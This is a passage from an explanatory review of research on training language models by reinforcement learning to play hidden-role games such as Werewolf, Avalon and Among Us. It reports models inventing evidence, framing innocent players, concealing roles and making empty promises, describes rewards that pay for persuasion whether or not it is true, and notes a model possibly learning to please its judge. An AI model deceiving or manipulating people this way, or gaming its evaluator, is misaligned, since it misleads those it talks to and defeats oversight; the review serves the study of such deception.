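Listeners didn't always respond to what a message meant. In a sample game on the project's website, Player 2 wrote that neither Player 4 nor Player 0 was the imposter, then voted against Player 4. Sarkar and colleagues take this as a sign that naming a player raises suspicion of them even when the message is favourable. If so, a crewmate can earn some of its speaking reward by repeating a name without giving an argument.

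The models made up some of the evidence. Sarkar and colleagues consider this potentially dangerous outside the game, but they don't count the made-up claims or compare them between versions of the training, so we can't tell from their results how much the speaking reward contributed.

Crewmates that learn against a fixed imposter might learn tricks that wouldn't work on a cleverer one. In iterated self-play, where the imposters adapt too, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56% after a few rounds, depending on the training run. The imposters learned to accuse another crewmate in return and to copy the way crewmates talked. Crewmates who hadn't seen the murder tended to support other players' claims, which sometimes helped the imposter. The crewmates' strategy held up against opponents of the same size and training, but we can't tell from this test how it would fare against a much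 stronger liar.

### Steering the next player's reply

Surveying beliefs in this way requires access to every listener's probabilities, which a model behind a commercial interface may not provide. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used another model as a stand-in for the listener. The title refers to an economic model in which a leader commits to an action and a follower then responds. A leader who can predict how the follower will respond can choose the action that produces the best response. In a discussion with a fixed speaking order, the current speaker is the leader and the next speaker is the follower.

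The training works on one speaking turn at a time:

1. A commercial language model, which knows the speaker's role, writes three replies that the speaker would like to hear from the next player and three that it would not.
2. The same model writes a draft message.
3. A smaller model, the Refiner, rewrites the draft in eight different ways. It is a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and it is the only model that training changes.
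4. A frozen version of Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, the Measurer, takes the next player's place. For each rewritten message, it calculates how likely it would be to give each of the six replies.
5. GRPO updates the Refiner using these scores.

The reward for a message u is

R(u) = Σₖ log P(dₖ | u) − Σₖ log P(nₖ | u)

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the desired replies and n₁, n₂ and n₃ the undesired ones. If one version of a message makes each desired reply twice as likely as another version does, and each undesired reply half as likely, its reward is higher by 6 × log 2, or about 4.16. The formula has no "before" measurement because GRPO doesn't need one. It compares eight messages written for the same moment, so anything they have in common cancels out.

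Zhang, Ye and colleagues trained the Refiner on 4,000 turns for each type of game, drawn from 500 recorded games. During training, they never continued a game to the vote, so the reward depended on the predicted reply, not on who won. The Measurer also received the next player's true role, which the speaker wouldn't know in a real game.

In the main test, the team ran 500 matches per game and filled each seat at random from a pool of agents. The table shows win rates for a prompted agent and a stronger agent, each with and without the Refiner. In Werewolf, the stronger agent is LSPO. In One Night Ultimate Werewolf, it is the policy that chooses honest or deceptive tactics. In Avalon, it is Strategist, which writes strategies as code.

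| Side | Prompted agent | With Refiner | Stronger agent | With Refiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf: villagers | 17.5% | 22.6% | 24.9% | 29.1% |
| Werewolf: Werewolves | 79.0% | 82.1% | 72.8% | 84.2% |
| Avalon: good side | 70.5% | 73.1% | 77.6% | 78.5% |
| Avalon: evil side | 16.0% | 30.9% | 27.0% | 35.2% |
| One Night: village side | 56.1% | 61.7% | 54.2% | 55.2% |
| One Night: Werewolf side | 40.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 50.6% |

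The Refiner helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The hidden side gained 6.7 percentage points on average and the majority side 3.2. Many of the individual differences are too small to trust, since each agent had only about 170 seats on the hidden side in Werewolf or Avalon, but evil players' 15-point gain in Avalon is harder to attribute to chance.

The effect was larger when a whole team used the Refiner against a team of prompted agents, with 50 matches for each setting. The villagers' win rate rose from 18% to 52%, and that of Avalon's evil side rose from 16% to 50%. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was simply asked to make the drafts more persuasive, without special training, villagers won only 22% of games and evil players 20%.

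Rewarding only the desired replies kept most of the benefit, while penalizing only the undesired ones had almost no effect. This may be because a speaker can make three particular replies unlikely by changing the subject, without getting anybody to say or do anything useful.

To check whether the Refiner influenced real replies as well as the Measurer's predictions, Zhang, Ye and colleagues compared what the next player said with the desired replies. On an embedding-based scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity rose from 0.53 before training to 0.73 after. This measure is fairly crude, because two replies about the same suspect can score as similar even if one disagrees with the accusation. The refined messages also became longer, which gave the next player more to repeat.

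Sixteen volunteers then played five games of Werewolf each, with six AI players per game. LSPO with the Refiner won 44% of its games, compared with 41% for LSPO alone and 40% for the humans. Human players cast an average of 0.39 votes per game against LSPO with the Refiner, compared with 0.54 against LSPO alone. These figures combine all roles, so they don't show whether people became slower to suspect Werewolves or just suspected fewer innocent players.

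In one printed example, the Refiner replaced a bare lie with a misleading argument. A Minion, one of the evil players in Avalon, wanted the group to approve a mission team that included it. Its draft read, "I am good. Please trust me and approve this team." In the refined message, the Minion didn't claim to be good. It argued that rejecting every unproven player would paralyse the group, said that a successful mission would prove its loyalty, and promised not to sabotage the mission. But a successful mission proves nothing about loyalty, because evil players can let a mission succeed to gain trust.

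The next speaker agreed with the Minion, but that speaker was the Assassin, the Minion's partner on the evil side. A partner's agreement is weak evidence that a message would persuade an opponent, which is a problem with scoring only one reply. However, Zhang, Ye and colleagues argue that influence on the next speaker spreads through the rest of the discussion, and a partner's support may well help to convince others.

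In a Werewolf example, the Seer had inspected Player 5 and learned that it was a Werewolf. The Seer's draft message revealed its role and the inspection result. The refined message hid both and accused Player 5 by citing its "quick, silent agreement" with another player the day before. This persuaded the next player, a villager, to join a correct accusation while concealing the Seer's real reason for making it.

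The method also works outside games with hidden roles. Zhang, Ye and colleagues trained another Refiner for a buyer haggling over a product's price, where the desired reply from the seller was a lower offer or an acceptance. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 33% to 47%, and the buyer's share of the gains from trade rose from 40% to 57%. The study doesn't report whether the buyer's claims were true.

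### Drawing votes to a player who is not the Werewolf

The next step is to reward a message for what the other players do. The preprint *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to play the Minion in One Night Werewolf, who knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf survives the vote. During the discussion, the Minion chooses a target who is not the Werewolf. It is rewarded according to how many of the others vote for that target and avoid voting for the Werewolf. The Minion picks its own target because a preset one might be someone no other player would plausibly suspect.

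The same researchers also trained models to influence votes on proposed teams in Avalon. The trained player sees the proposed team and writes one public message. The other players vote once without reading the message and again after reading it. The reward depends on whether the second vote has the intended result, with a bonus for votes that moved in that direction. The bonus matters because a useless message can still be followed by the intended result if most players already agreed. Comparing the two votes also gives more direct evidence of influence than the final vote alone, although a language model may change its vote just because it is asked twice.

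The table shows the change from the first 20 to the last 20 training steps.

| Model | One Night: votes for the Minion's target | One Night: votes that avoid the Werewolf | One Night: Werewolf side's win rate | Avalon: intended approval result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | +28.7 | +36.5 | +48.0 | +16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.8 | +12.2 | +16.5 | +21.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | +5.8 | +3.4 | +5.8 | +18.1 |
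| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.1 | +3.3 | +4.1 | +10.6 |

These changes are probably in percentage points. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues print them with a percent sign, but they use percentage points for the same kind of comparison in another experiment, where models learned to work out players' roles. A gain of 11.8 percentage points would raise a rate of 40% to 51.8%, while a relative increase of 11.8% would raise it to only 44.7%.

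Every model moved in the rewarded direction, but the smallest gains for the Minion, of two or three points, may be noise, because results varied widely between runs of the same model. In four repeat runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of votes for the chosen target rose by 7.0, 10.9, 16.5 and 26.3 points. The preprint reports no repeat runs for DeepSeek-7B, which had by far the largest gain. It also labels one DeepSeek curve in the role-guessing experiment a placeholder for an unfinished run, so some of its results may change.

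For every model except DeepSeek-7B, team approval was easier to influence than the choice of a suspect. A proposed team gives the speaker something definite to argue about, and the listeners only have to approve or reject it. To influence the choice of a suspect, a Minion has to pick a believable one, make the case and get several players to agree on the same name.

Both experiments measured success during training, against other players that didn't learn, so a model could have learned what persuades those particular players. Qwen2.5-7B wrote much longer messages as it improved, while DeepSeek-7B's messages to the other voters in Avalon became shorter, so length can't explain all the gains. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of evidence, clarity, repetition, confidence and quirks of the listening models. They also didn't count false statements. A Minion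 that accuses its target is framing an innocent player, but it could also attract votes to that player with hints or vague remarks.

### Where truth enters the reward

Apart from differences in measurement, all these rewards follow a similar pattern. The designer or the speaker picks a target response, x, and the reward grows as a message makes each listener k more likely to give it:

R = Σₖ [ Pₖ(x | after the message) − Pₖ(x | before the message) ]

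For Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates, x is a vote for the real imposter. Their reward is truth-directed, because a message earns more when it makes listeners' beliefs about who the imposter is more accurate. For the Minion, x is a vote for somebody who is not the Werewolf, so the Minion earns more as the group's beliefs become less accurate. The reward in *The Stackelberg Speaker* is truth-indifferent. There, x is any reply that suits the speaker, such as an accurate accusation when the Seer is speaking or a false one when a Werewolf is, and the formula scores both the same way.

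A persuasion reward therefore favours true beliefs only if the designer builds truth into its target. Reversing the reward's sign is enough to remove it, and Sarkar and colleagues do this for their imposters, whose speaking reward is the negative of the crewmates'. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues suggest limiting such rewards with requirements such as truthfulness and consent. They also define an influence reward for each side in Werewolf. Villagers earn theirs when others follow them in voting against a Werewolf, and Werewolves earn theirs when villagers suspect one another or leave the Werewolves alone.

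Rewarding a speaker for moving listeners toward the truth gives it a reason to be right, because an honest but mistaken accusation lowers its reward. Persuasion without that incentive can hurt the speaker's own side. In a separate test without any training, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues asked models playing villagers to plan how they would influence the others. Qwen3-4B's win rate fell from 21% to 12%, but it rose to 34% when the model also had to write down whom it suspected. The other four models did slightly or moderately better with the influence instruction alone.

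Even a truth-directed reward checks only the conclusion and not the argument for it. In the Among Us example, Blue earns 0.60 whether or not it really saw Red leave the room. Suppose Blue saw nothing but believes with probability p that Red is the imposter. If Blue honestly says that it suspects Red, B rises by 0.2 if Red is the imposter and falls by 0.1 if not. Now suppose that an invented sighting is three times as convincing, so that B rises by 0.6 or falls by 0.3. The expected rewards are

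honest suspicion: 0.2p − 0.1(1 − p) = 0.3p − 0.1

invented sighting: 0.6p − 0.3(1 − p) = 0.9p − 0.3

When p is above one third, both are positive, and the invented sighting always earns three times as much. An honest "I saw nothing" earns about zero. The numbers are made up, but the pattern holds whenever listeners can't check the false evidence and it moves them further than an honest guess would.

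The reward can also discourage players from correcting each other. Suppose Yellow was with Blue at the time and points out that Blue couldn't have seen Red. If the others believe Yellow, B falls, so Yellow loses reward for a true statement while Blue keeps its 0.60.

Learning to listen only partly protects crewmates from deception. The listening loss trains them to trust accusations to the extent that accusations tend to identify the real imposter. It doesn't train them to reject invented sightings, because believing an invented sighting of the real imposter lowers the loss. An imposter can exploit that trust by making the same kind of claim about someone else. Sarkar and colleagues' imposters did this when they copied the crewmates' way of talking and accused them in return.

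## Is winning or losing a good enough signal to learn from?

A persuasion reward requires a designer to decide what listeners should believe or do. An outcome reward, based only on winning or losing, avoids that decision, but two research teams reached opposite conclusions about whether a model can learn from it alone. In October 2026, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues reported that models trained this way improved little and unreliably. In November, He and colleagues reported that such training raised a small model's win rate from 57% to 81%.

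### From eight results to one update

Both teams used GRPO, which judges each game against others played under similar conditions. Suppose the program deals the roles for a game of Werewolf, makes the model a Werewolf, and plays that deal eight times. The roles and seating stay the same, but the model picks its words partly at random, so the games turn out differently. Say the model's side wins three of the eight. With a reward R of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or 0.484. A game's advantage, A, is its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

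A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

won: (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29

lost: (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77

Rewards of +1 and −1 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

The update then adjusts the probability of every token that the model wrote, in every turn of all eight games. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the starting model, it increases this sum:

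Σ A × log π(token | text before it)

Training makes tokens from won games more likely and tokens from lost games less likely. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues also limit how much a single update can change a token's probability.

Suppose that in one of the games it won, the Werewolf said "I am a Villager", correctly pointed out that player 3 had changed their vote, and wished everyone good morning. The lie, the honest remark and the greeting all get +1.29.

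Differences between remarks appear only over several games. If the Werewolf tells the lie in two of the won games and one of the lost ones, the lie's total is 2 × 1.29 − 0.77, or about +1.8. If it makes the honest remark in one won game and four lost ones, that remark's total is about −1.8. A greeting made in all eight games totals zero. With so few games, these totals are mostly luck, so the model has to play a great many deals before useful habits stand out.

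If all eight games end the same way, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the deal. *CIGPO* (2026), a study of models that answer questions by reading several documents, describes a run where this happened in every group. All the answers earned the same penalty, so the model had no better answer to learn from and could not recover. In a game, the problem grows as the model improves. The chance of eight identical results is less than 1% for a deal that the model wins half the time, but rises to 66% for one that it wins 95% of the time.

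### Six games with unstable results

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues trained a model on each of six games. The model took one seat, and its role and side varied from game to game. Fixed models that had not been trained for the game filled the other seats. The reward was 1 if the model's side won and 0 if it lost.

Besides both kinds of Werewolf and Avalon, the games included Secret Hitler, Spyfall and Deception: Murder in Hong Kong. In Secret Hitler, players elect governments whose policies give clues about the hidden team. In Spyfall, everyone except the spy knows a location, and the spy tries to hide that they don't. In Deception, players use clues to identify a murderer.

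| Game | Average reward during training | How the reward changed |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | not given | peaked near 0.88, ended near 0.38 |
| One Night Werewolf | 0.52 | ended close to where it started |
| Avalon | 0.25 | rose from 0.23 to 0.39 |
| Secret Hitler | 0.61 | ended at 0.63 |
| Spyfall | 0.40 | mostly flat, ended near 0.50 |
| Deception | 0.48 | peaked near 0.75, ended near 0.50 |

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues consider Secret Hitler the clearest success, although its final reward was barely higher than its average. They attribute the weak results to the difficulty of determining how much a single message or vote contributed to the game's outcome.

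Some of the swings may come from small samples. The peak and final rewards for Werewolf, Secret Hitler, Spyfall and Deception are all multiples of one eighth after rounding, which would happen if each point on the curves averaged eight games. The Avalon figures don't fit this pattern, so this is only a guess. If it is right, a model with a constant 50% chance of winning each game would have about a 97% chance of reaching 0.88 at some point in 100 steps, and could easily end on 0.38. The Werewolf curve would then be consistent with no learning.

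In a further experiment, the model kept the same Avalon role throughout training. When the good side completes its missions, the Assassin can still win for the evil side by naming Merlin, the good player who knows who is evil. The model improved steadily as the Assassin, but its results stayed noisy as a Minion, an ordinary good player or Merlin. As the Assassin, it learned to keep quiet and watch rather than to tell better lies, often just agreeing briefly with the others during the missions and then making its guess at the end. An outcome reward can evidently work when one decision settles much of the result.

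### Rewarding steps towards a win

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues had more success when they rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for guessing roles from records of games. Its accuracy in telling good players from evil ones in Avalon rose from about 55% to 78%, and in finding Werewolves from 46% to 65%. The model improved most on later days of a Werewolf game, when it had more statements and votes to use.

They then trained the whole good side at once, using one model for all its players. Each player's private role and observations went into its own prompt. The reward for a game was a weighted sum:

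R = a × reading + b × influence + c × events − d × invalid output − e × leaks

"Reading" is how accurately the players identify hidden roles. A list of suspects is scored by F1, which combines the share of listed suspects who are Werewolves with the share of all Werewolves who are listed. A player who names two suspects in a game with three Werewolves, and is right about one, scores 0.4. "Influence" is how often other players follow a controlled player in voting against a Werewolf. "Events" are intermediate successes such as removing a Werewolf, and "leaks" are forbidden disclosures of private information. Winning the game does not itself earn a reward.

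The good side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, and from about 10% to at least 95% in the nine-player version. In Avalon it rose from almost zero to between 65% and 75%.

The trained model also played 100 games of nine-player Werewolf against each of nine other models. It won 72% against Kimi-K2.5, 81% against Qwen3-Next-80B, and between 87% and 96% against the other seven. The comparison doesn't include the untrained good side against these opponents, so it can't show how much of each win rate came from training. But the high rates make it unlikely that the model learned only how to beat its training opponent.

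This success is weaker evidence against outcome rewards than it seems, because the reward was not the only change. The earlier experiments trained one player in changing roles, while this one trained a whole side. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues say that outcome rewards were also unstable in preliminary runs of the new set-up, but they give no figures. The influence score is also easier to raise when the other villagers are copies of the same model, since copies may agree for reasons that would not persuade anyone else. A villager team that keeps earning the reward for removing Werewolves will usually win, so the new reward includes much of the old one, split into smaller rewards.

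Intermediate rewards can also go wrong. *AVCORP* (2026), a study of how models can identify and resist deception, used five GRPO rewards for the model's output, and four of them plateaued during training. Two of the rewards for reasoning about other players reached their maximum even though the model had not identified the Evil players. The revised version replaced them with rewards that check the model's suspicions against the real roles.

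Zhang, Zhai and colleagues also tested the trained good side by collecting ratings of complete nine-player games. Raters saw the roles, speeches, votes and private notes, but not which version of the model had played. On a scale from 1 to 5, average overall value rose from 1.43 before training to 2.52 after, and strategic correctness rose from 1.21 to 2.38. The rating for human-like play rose only from 1.64 to 2.00, which could be due to chance. The trained model still made repetitive accusations and changed its suspicions abruptly.

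The preprint is unclear about who gave these ratings. It attributes them to invited human participants, but also reports a check that excludes games with Qwen3.7-Plus as the opponent because of overlap with "the scalable evaluator", which suggests that a language model did some of the rating. The games in that part of the evaluation form 74 matched pairs, so if each game received one rating, they account for 148 of the 178 ratings. Raters could also see how each game went, which may have raised the trained model's scores even though they were told not to give high marks just for winning.

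### Imitation followed by reinforcement

He and colleagues took their games from an environment with 22 social games. *SocialGym* (2026), which introduced the environment, mostly tested prompting, with mixed results. Villagers who followed one written strategy, announcing test votes to see who objected, cast 48% of their votes against a Werewolf, compared with 68% without it. The study left open whether reinforcement learning on game results would do better.

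He and colleagues trained on three of the games. In their version of Werewolf, two of the six players are Werewolves. In Undercover, four players share a secret word and two others have a related one, such as "lawn mower" instead of "vacuum cleaner". Players see only their own word, so they must work out from each other's descriptions who has the same one. In Insider, five players ask yes-or-no questions to find a secret word that one of them already knows. If they find it, they vote on who that player is.

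GRPO started from models that had already learned to imitate winning players' turns. The model being trained took one seat, frozen copies of its imitation-trained version played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B played the other side. Each update used 36 deals, 12 for each of the three games, and the program played every deal eight times, for a total of 288 games per update and nearly 52,000 over the main run's 180 updates. The reward came from the game's result, with a penalty for replies the program couldn't read as a move.

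For testing, each model controlled a whole team against Gemma-3-27B in 360 games, split evenly between the two sides.

| Model | Untrained | After imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29% | 49% | 81% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33% | 57% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42% | 61% | 82% |

GPT-4o won 58% of the same kind of games, and GPT-5-mini won 64%. Giving untrained Qwen3-4B playbooks written by GPT-5 raised its win rate to only 42%. Each win rate is based on 360 games, so gains of more than 20 points from GRPO are too large to be due to chance.

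The three models finished level, although the largest has almost 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. Perhaps they all learned what works against Gemma-3-27B, in which case general skill would matter less. Qwen3-4B gained less against a model it had never faced, Qwen3.8-27B, with its win rate rising from 46% to 57%. Its gains were also smaller in games it had not trained on.

He and colleagues repeated the 4B run with the full recipe and reached 81% again. They also ran a smaller version ten times, with half as many games per update. These runs averaged 75.1% after 180 updates and 75.0% after 240, with individual runs between 72.5% and 79.2%. Their standard deviation was about two percentage points, roughly what chance alone could produce in a test of 360 games. Every one of these runs beat the imitation-trained model at every checkpoint, so the improvement on the training games was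 not the result of one lucky run.

### Training one seat, a team or everyone

The researchers also varied how many seats the trained model controlled. The 4B model's win rate on the three games rose to 68.1% after 40 updates when training one seat, 67.5% after 60 updates when training a whole team against Gemma-3-27B, and 68.6% after 40 updates in self-play with separate advantages for each team. The self-play model hadn't played against Gemma-3-27B in training, so at least the early gains didn't depend on practising against that opponent.

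After 180 updates, whole-team training reached 80.3% and single-seat training 81.1%, too close to tell apart. He et al. preferred the single seat because it did better in games outside the training set. Self-play broke down near update 90, when the model's replies began running until they hit the length limit, and restarting the run didn't help.

They don't identify the cause, but similar failures occur in other multi-turn training. In *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), models trained with GRPO to search for information began to produce garbled symbols and then repeated words. The study links this to negative advantages that persistently outweigh positive ones. Updates keep making well-formed sentences less likely because they led to wrong answers, and there are too few successes to pull the model back towards normal language. *Turn-PPO* (2025) also reports sudden collapses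 in multi-turn GRPO training, which several adjustments failed to prevent, and suggests that noisy advantage estimates contribute to them.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) write in *Survive or Collapse* that collapse in self-play is common and poorly understood. A strict filter on training tasks prevented it with every reward they tried, while changing the reward without the filter did not. But their models invented their own practice tasks, so the filter wouldn't carry over directly to a game with fixed rules. The single-seat runs by He and colleagues used GRPO without collapsing, which suggests that their problem came from combining GRPO with self-play.

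### One model in every role

*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces OMAR, a method for group conversations built on self-play. A single model plays every participant, with a different role in each prompt. All participants write at the same time, and each sees the others' messages before the next turn.

This arrangement rules out the usual GRPO comparison, which relies on attempts that don't affect each other, such as eight separate games of one deal. The players in one conversation influence each other and determine the result together. Jiang and colleagues therefore use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward still to come. PPO calculates the advantage by comparing what happens with the critic's predictions.

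OMAR first calculates an advantage for each turn. If rₜ is the reward at turn t and Vₜ is the critic's prediction at the turn's last token, a simplified form is

δₜ = rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ  and  Aₜ = δₜ + λ Aₜ₊₁

where λ controls how much credit flows back from later turns. Suppose a Werewolf speaks three times and its side wins, which is worth 1. If the predictions for the three turns are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, the values of δ are +0.2, −0.3 and +0.6. With λ at 0.9, the advantages are +0.42, +0.24 and +0.60. Under GRPO, all three turns would have had the same advantage. The method then repeats the calculation within each turn, treating the turn's advantage as a reward at the end, so individual tokens get different advantages too.

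The second turn in this example still gets a positive advantage, even though the prediction fell after it. Jiang and colleagues found this a serious problem in practice, because a bad turn can get credit if the player's side wins. The problem is worse in Werewolf, because one side always wins, even when every player talks nonsense.

OMAR's training had three safeguards. First, the model began by imitating good examples, such as games between human experts. Second, during reinforcement learning, GPT-5 checked whether each message sounded natural, showed some reasoning, had the right format, and avoided faults such as repeating the instructions. A turn that failed received zero reward. Third, training was stopped when too many turns failed these checks or the model's choices became increasingly random. The OMAR paper reports that training easily failed without these safeguards. OMAR's results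 therefore don't come from wins and losses alone, although none of the checks concerned honesty.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to play Werewolf with a reward of 1 for the winning side and 0 for the losing side, reduced by a quarter for players eliminated early. The Werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72% with the trained model. Werewolves who survived to the end also appeared to deceive more than those eliminated earlier. Survivors concealed their identity, for example by posing as the Seer, in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for eliminated Werewolves. They tried to turn votes against villagers in 43%, compared with 26%. These figures compare survivors with eliminated players rather than the model before and after training, so they suggest which behaviour the reward would favour but don't show how much training increased it.

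The other test used SOTOPIA, an environment where two characters with private goals hold a conversation. The reward was a score from GPT-5, which judged seven qualities, including whether each character achieved its goal. In 100 conversations with untrained Qwen2.5-7B, the trained version of that model did moderately better on the qualities it had trained for. Its advantage was larger on some qualities outside the reward, especially seeking compromise. But GPT-5 also judged the tests, so the model may partly have learned to produce what GPT-5 scores highly.

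In one of these conversations, a character who wants fried chicken tonight promises to go to a salad bar tomorrow. Jiang and colleagues count such promises as a social skill. The conversation ends before anyone can find out whether the character keeps the promise, so an empty promise earns as much as a sincere one.

### Why did the two outcome-only studies disagree?

He and colleagues describe the October preprint as the closest work to their own, but they didn't test why its results differed from theirs. Both teams trained a single player that depended on teammates it couldn't control, so this dependence alone doesn't explain the difference or make outcome rewards useless.

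Imitation is a more promising explanation. The models trained by He and colleagues had learned from winners before reinforcement began, while Zhang, Zhai and colleagues describe no such stage. Jiang and colleagues' experience also supports this explanation, although they combined imitation with two other protections. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) notes that training often fails when models start without preparation and learn only from results. It also finds that simple outcome rewards can work well once training is stable.

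However, it isn't clear how imitation would have helped. The Avalon model already won 23% of its games at the start, so only about 12% of groups of eight would contain no win, and it probably didn't lack wins to learn from. Imitation may have helped more by making the models coherent. The share of Qwen3-4B's speeches that were incoherent fell from 17% to 5% after imitation, which would make the results less noisy. Models also learned to win from Zhang, Zhai and colleagues' other reward, with no imitation stage described, so imitation can't be essential for every reward. The direct test would be to run He and colleagues' GRPO training from the untrained model, which nobody has yet done.

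Repeating identical deals probably helps too. He and colleagues compared eight games with the same roles and seats. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues say only that the games in a group had "the same or comparable" conditions, and their model's role varied during training. Suppose that, in one group, the model won three of four games as a Werewolf and one of four as a villager. Every win would have an advantage of +1 and every loss −1, so its Werewolf games would average +0.5 and its villager games −0.5, however well it played. Training would then reward whatever Werewolves typically say, just because their role is easier.

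Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, avoid this problem by comparing each result with the average for the same role. They trained Qwen3-4B by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a small cooperative card game, and it improved at all three. These games have only two players and no hidden teams, so they are much easier to learn from than Werewolf. When Zhang, Zhai and colleagues kept the role fixed in their Avalon experiment, only the Assassin clearly improved, which suggests that mixed roles were not the whole problem. Even with a fixed role, the other players' roles and seats can still change.

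The evidence about the other players is weaker. He and colleagues used a strong opponent and teammates who had learned from winning games. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues used models that hadn't been trained for the game, and their mistakes may have hidden the effect of the trained player's choices. That explanation is plausible but untested. A fixed, strong opponent can't be necessary for early progress, since self-play did equally well for the first 40 updates. It may still help later because it doesn't change as the model learns.

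It is also unclear whether the mix of games matters. He and colleagues trained on three games together, while the October experiments used one at a time. A mixture could prevent a model from settling into habits that suit only one game, but He and colleagues didn't train a model on a single game for comparison. Yuan and colleagues did train single-game models, and these also improved at the games they trained on. Werewolf is the only game that both of the disagreeing studies trained on, and they may have used different rules and numbers of players.

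The number of games used for each update could matter as much as any of these. If the October curves really averaged eight games per update, He and colleagues used 36 times as many. Their ten smaller runs give this explanation some support. With half as many games per update, the models won about six percentage points less often after 180 updates, although those runs also trained on slightly outdated games. The smaller runs still used 144 games per update, and all ten of them learned.

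## Do models trained to win lie more often?

Rewarding wins makes lies more common only if lies tend to win, so we can't predict from theory alone whether a model will lie more or less after training. The direct test is to label the lies in the same model's statements from before and after training and compare how often they occur. Among the training studies described so far, only He and colleagues report this comparison. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues measured wins, role-guessing and influence over votes, and the other studies give examples of lies without counting them at each stage of training.

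### Deception without training for the game

Milkowski and Weninger studied models that had not been trained to play Among Us. They ran 1,100 games across 11 set-ups with four to eight players, and at each meeting every survivor spoke three times before the vote. Gemini, a commercial language model, sorted the statements into falsification, concealment, equivocation and unusable text. In a sample of 50, Gemini agreed with the human labels 86% of the time, more often than the two human labellers agreed with each other. Gemini sorted the full set three times and gave 87% of statements the same label each time.

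Equivocation accounted for 91.2% of the labelled statements, falsification for 2.2% and concealment for 0.7%. The other 6% were unusable. The listed categories don't include one for honest statements, so these figures don't measure how often the players deceived. Equivocation was also the most common label for crewmates, who had no crime to hide, so much of it may be vague talk.

Outright lies were rare because players rarely made claims of fact. Gemini also sorted 34,882 statements by purpose, and 98% were suggestions or instructions, such as "Let's all check Electrical next." Claims of fact made up 1.7% of what imposters said and 0.5% of what crewmates said.

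Deception was not reliably linked to winning. Falsification made up 1.7% of the labelled statements in won games and 2.3% in lost ones, and the mix of labels didn't differ significantly between the two. Equivocation rose with the number of ejections (correlation 0.57), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. But games with more ejections also tend to have more meetings, and therefore more statements of every kind.

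Other untrained models seem to deceive far more or far less depending on who counts the deceptions. In Jin and colleagues' records, GPT-4 chose a deceptive tactic for 75% of its speeches as a Werewolf. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), each player in a game of Werewolf privately judged whether its own statements were deceptive. The abstract reports that Werewolves deceived in 31% of turns, but the results section reports that players of all roles labelled 69.4% of their statements deceptive. Werewolves gave this label to 56 of 74 statements (76%) and Villagers to 107 of 150 (71%). Leaving out relevant information counted as deception, and Villagers often reported hedging or holding something back.

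The labels for lies have to follow the same rules at every stage of training, so a lying rate from one study can't serve as the "before" figure for another.

### What changed during training

He and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B at four stages: untrained, after imitating winners, and after 180 and 240 updates of reinforcement learning. At each stage it played the same 720 deals against Gemma-3-27B, taking the hidden side in half of them. The deals covered the three training games and three others.

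Claude Sonnet 5.5 then labelled every public speech by the Qwen team with whichever of twelve labels applied. It was given all the roles and each player's private information, but not the stage of training or who won. The trained model's recognizable habits, such as copying other players' speeches, may have revealed the stage of training.

| Share of hidden players' speeches | Untrained | After imitation | 180 updates | 240 updates |
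|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| Known falsehood (without Undercover) | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| White lie | 7% | 10% | 6% | 3% |

A white lie here means feigned agreement, praise, thanks or reassurance that contradicts what the speaker knows or how the speaker votes next. Attempts to frame another player are often mildly worded. After 240 updates, a spy in Resistance said a loyal player's "consistent push for himself is very suspicious."

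He and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning changes how hidden players deceive rather than how much. The rise in framing from 22% to 34% is too large to be sampling noise. It would be more than three times its standard error even if each of the 360 hidden-side games had supplied only one speech. On the same assumption, the drop in known falsehoods from 13% to 8% would be about twice its standard error, and the further drop to 7% would be indistinguishable from noise. There were certainly more speeches than that, which makes the differences more reliable, though speeches from the same game aren't independent.

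The labels themselves are harder to assess. Each had to come with an exact quotation from the speech, and He et al. dropped the 68 labels out of 19,798 that didn't. This check rules out invented quotations, but a genuine quotation can still have the wrong label.

The researchers also checked 40 labels themselves. They agreed with all 16 for framing and white lies, 7 of 8 for repeating earlier speeches, and about 6 of 8 each for citing evidence and for reasoning about what others know. If those last two kinds had eight labels each, the groups add up to 40, so the check did not include known falsehoods, which was the label that fell most during training.

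A perfect score on 16 labels is also compatible with an error rate of up to about 20%, and reading the labels that the labelling model assigned can't reveal the lies it missed. If the trained model's lies were subtler, the labelling model might have missed more of them, which would have lowered the measured rate of lying without any change in honesty. The study had no separate human evaluation to rule this out. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), which analyses model-generated dialogue in Chinese Werewolf, similarly cautions that earlier research motivates its rating categories but does not validate them as measures of deception by language models.

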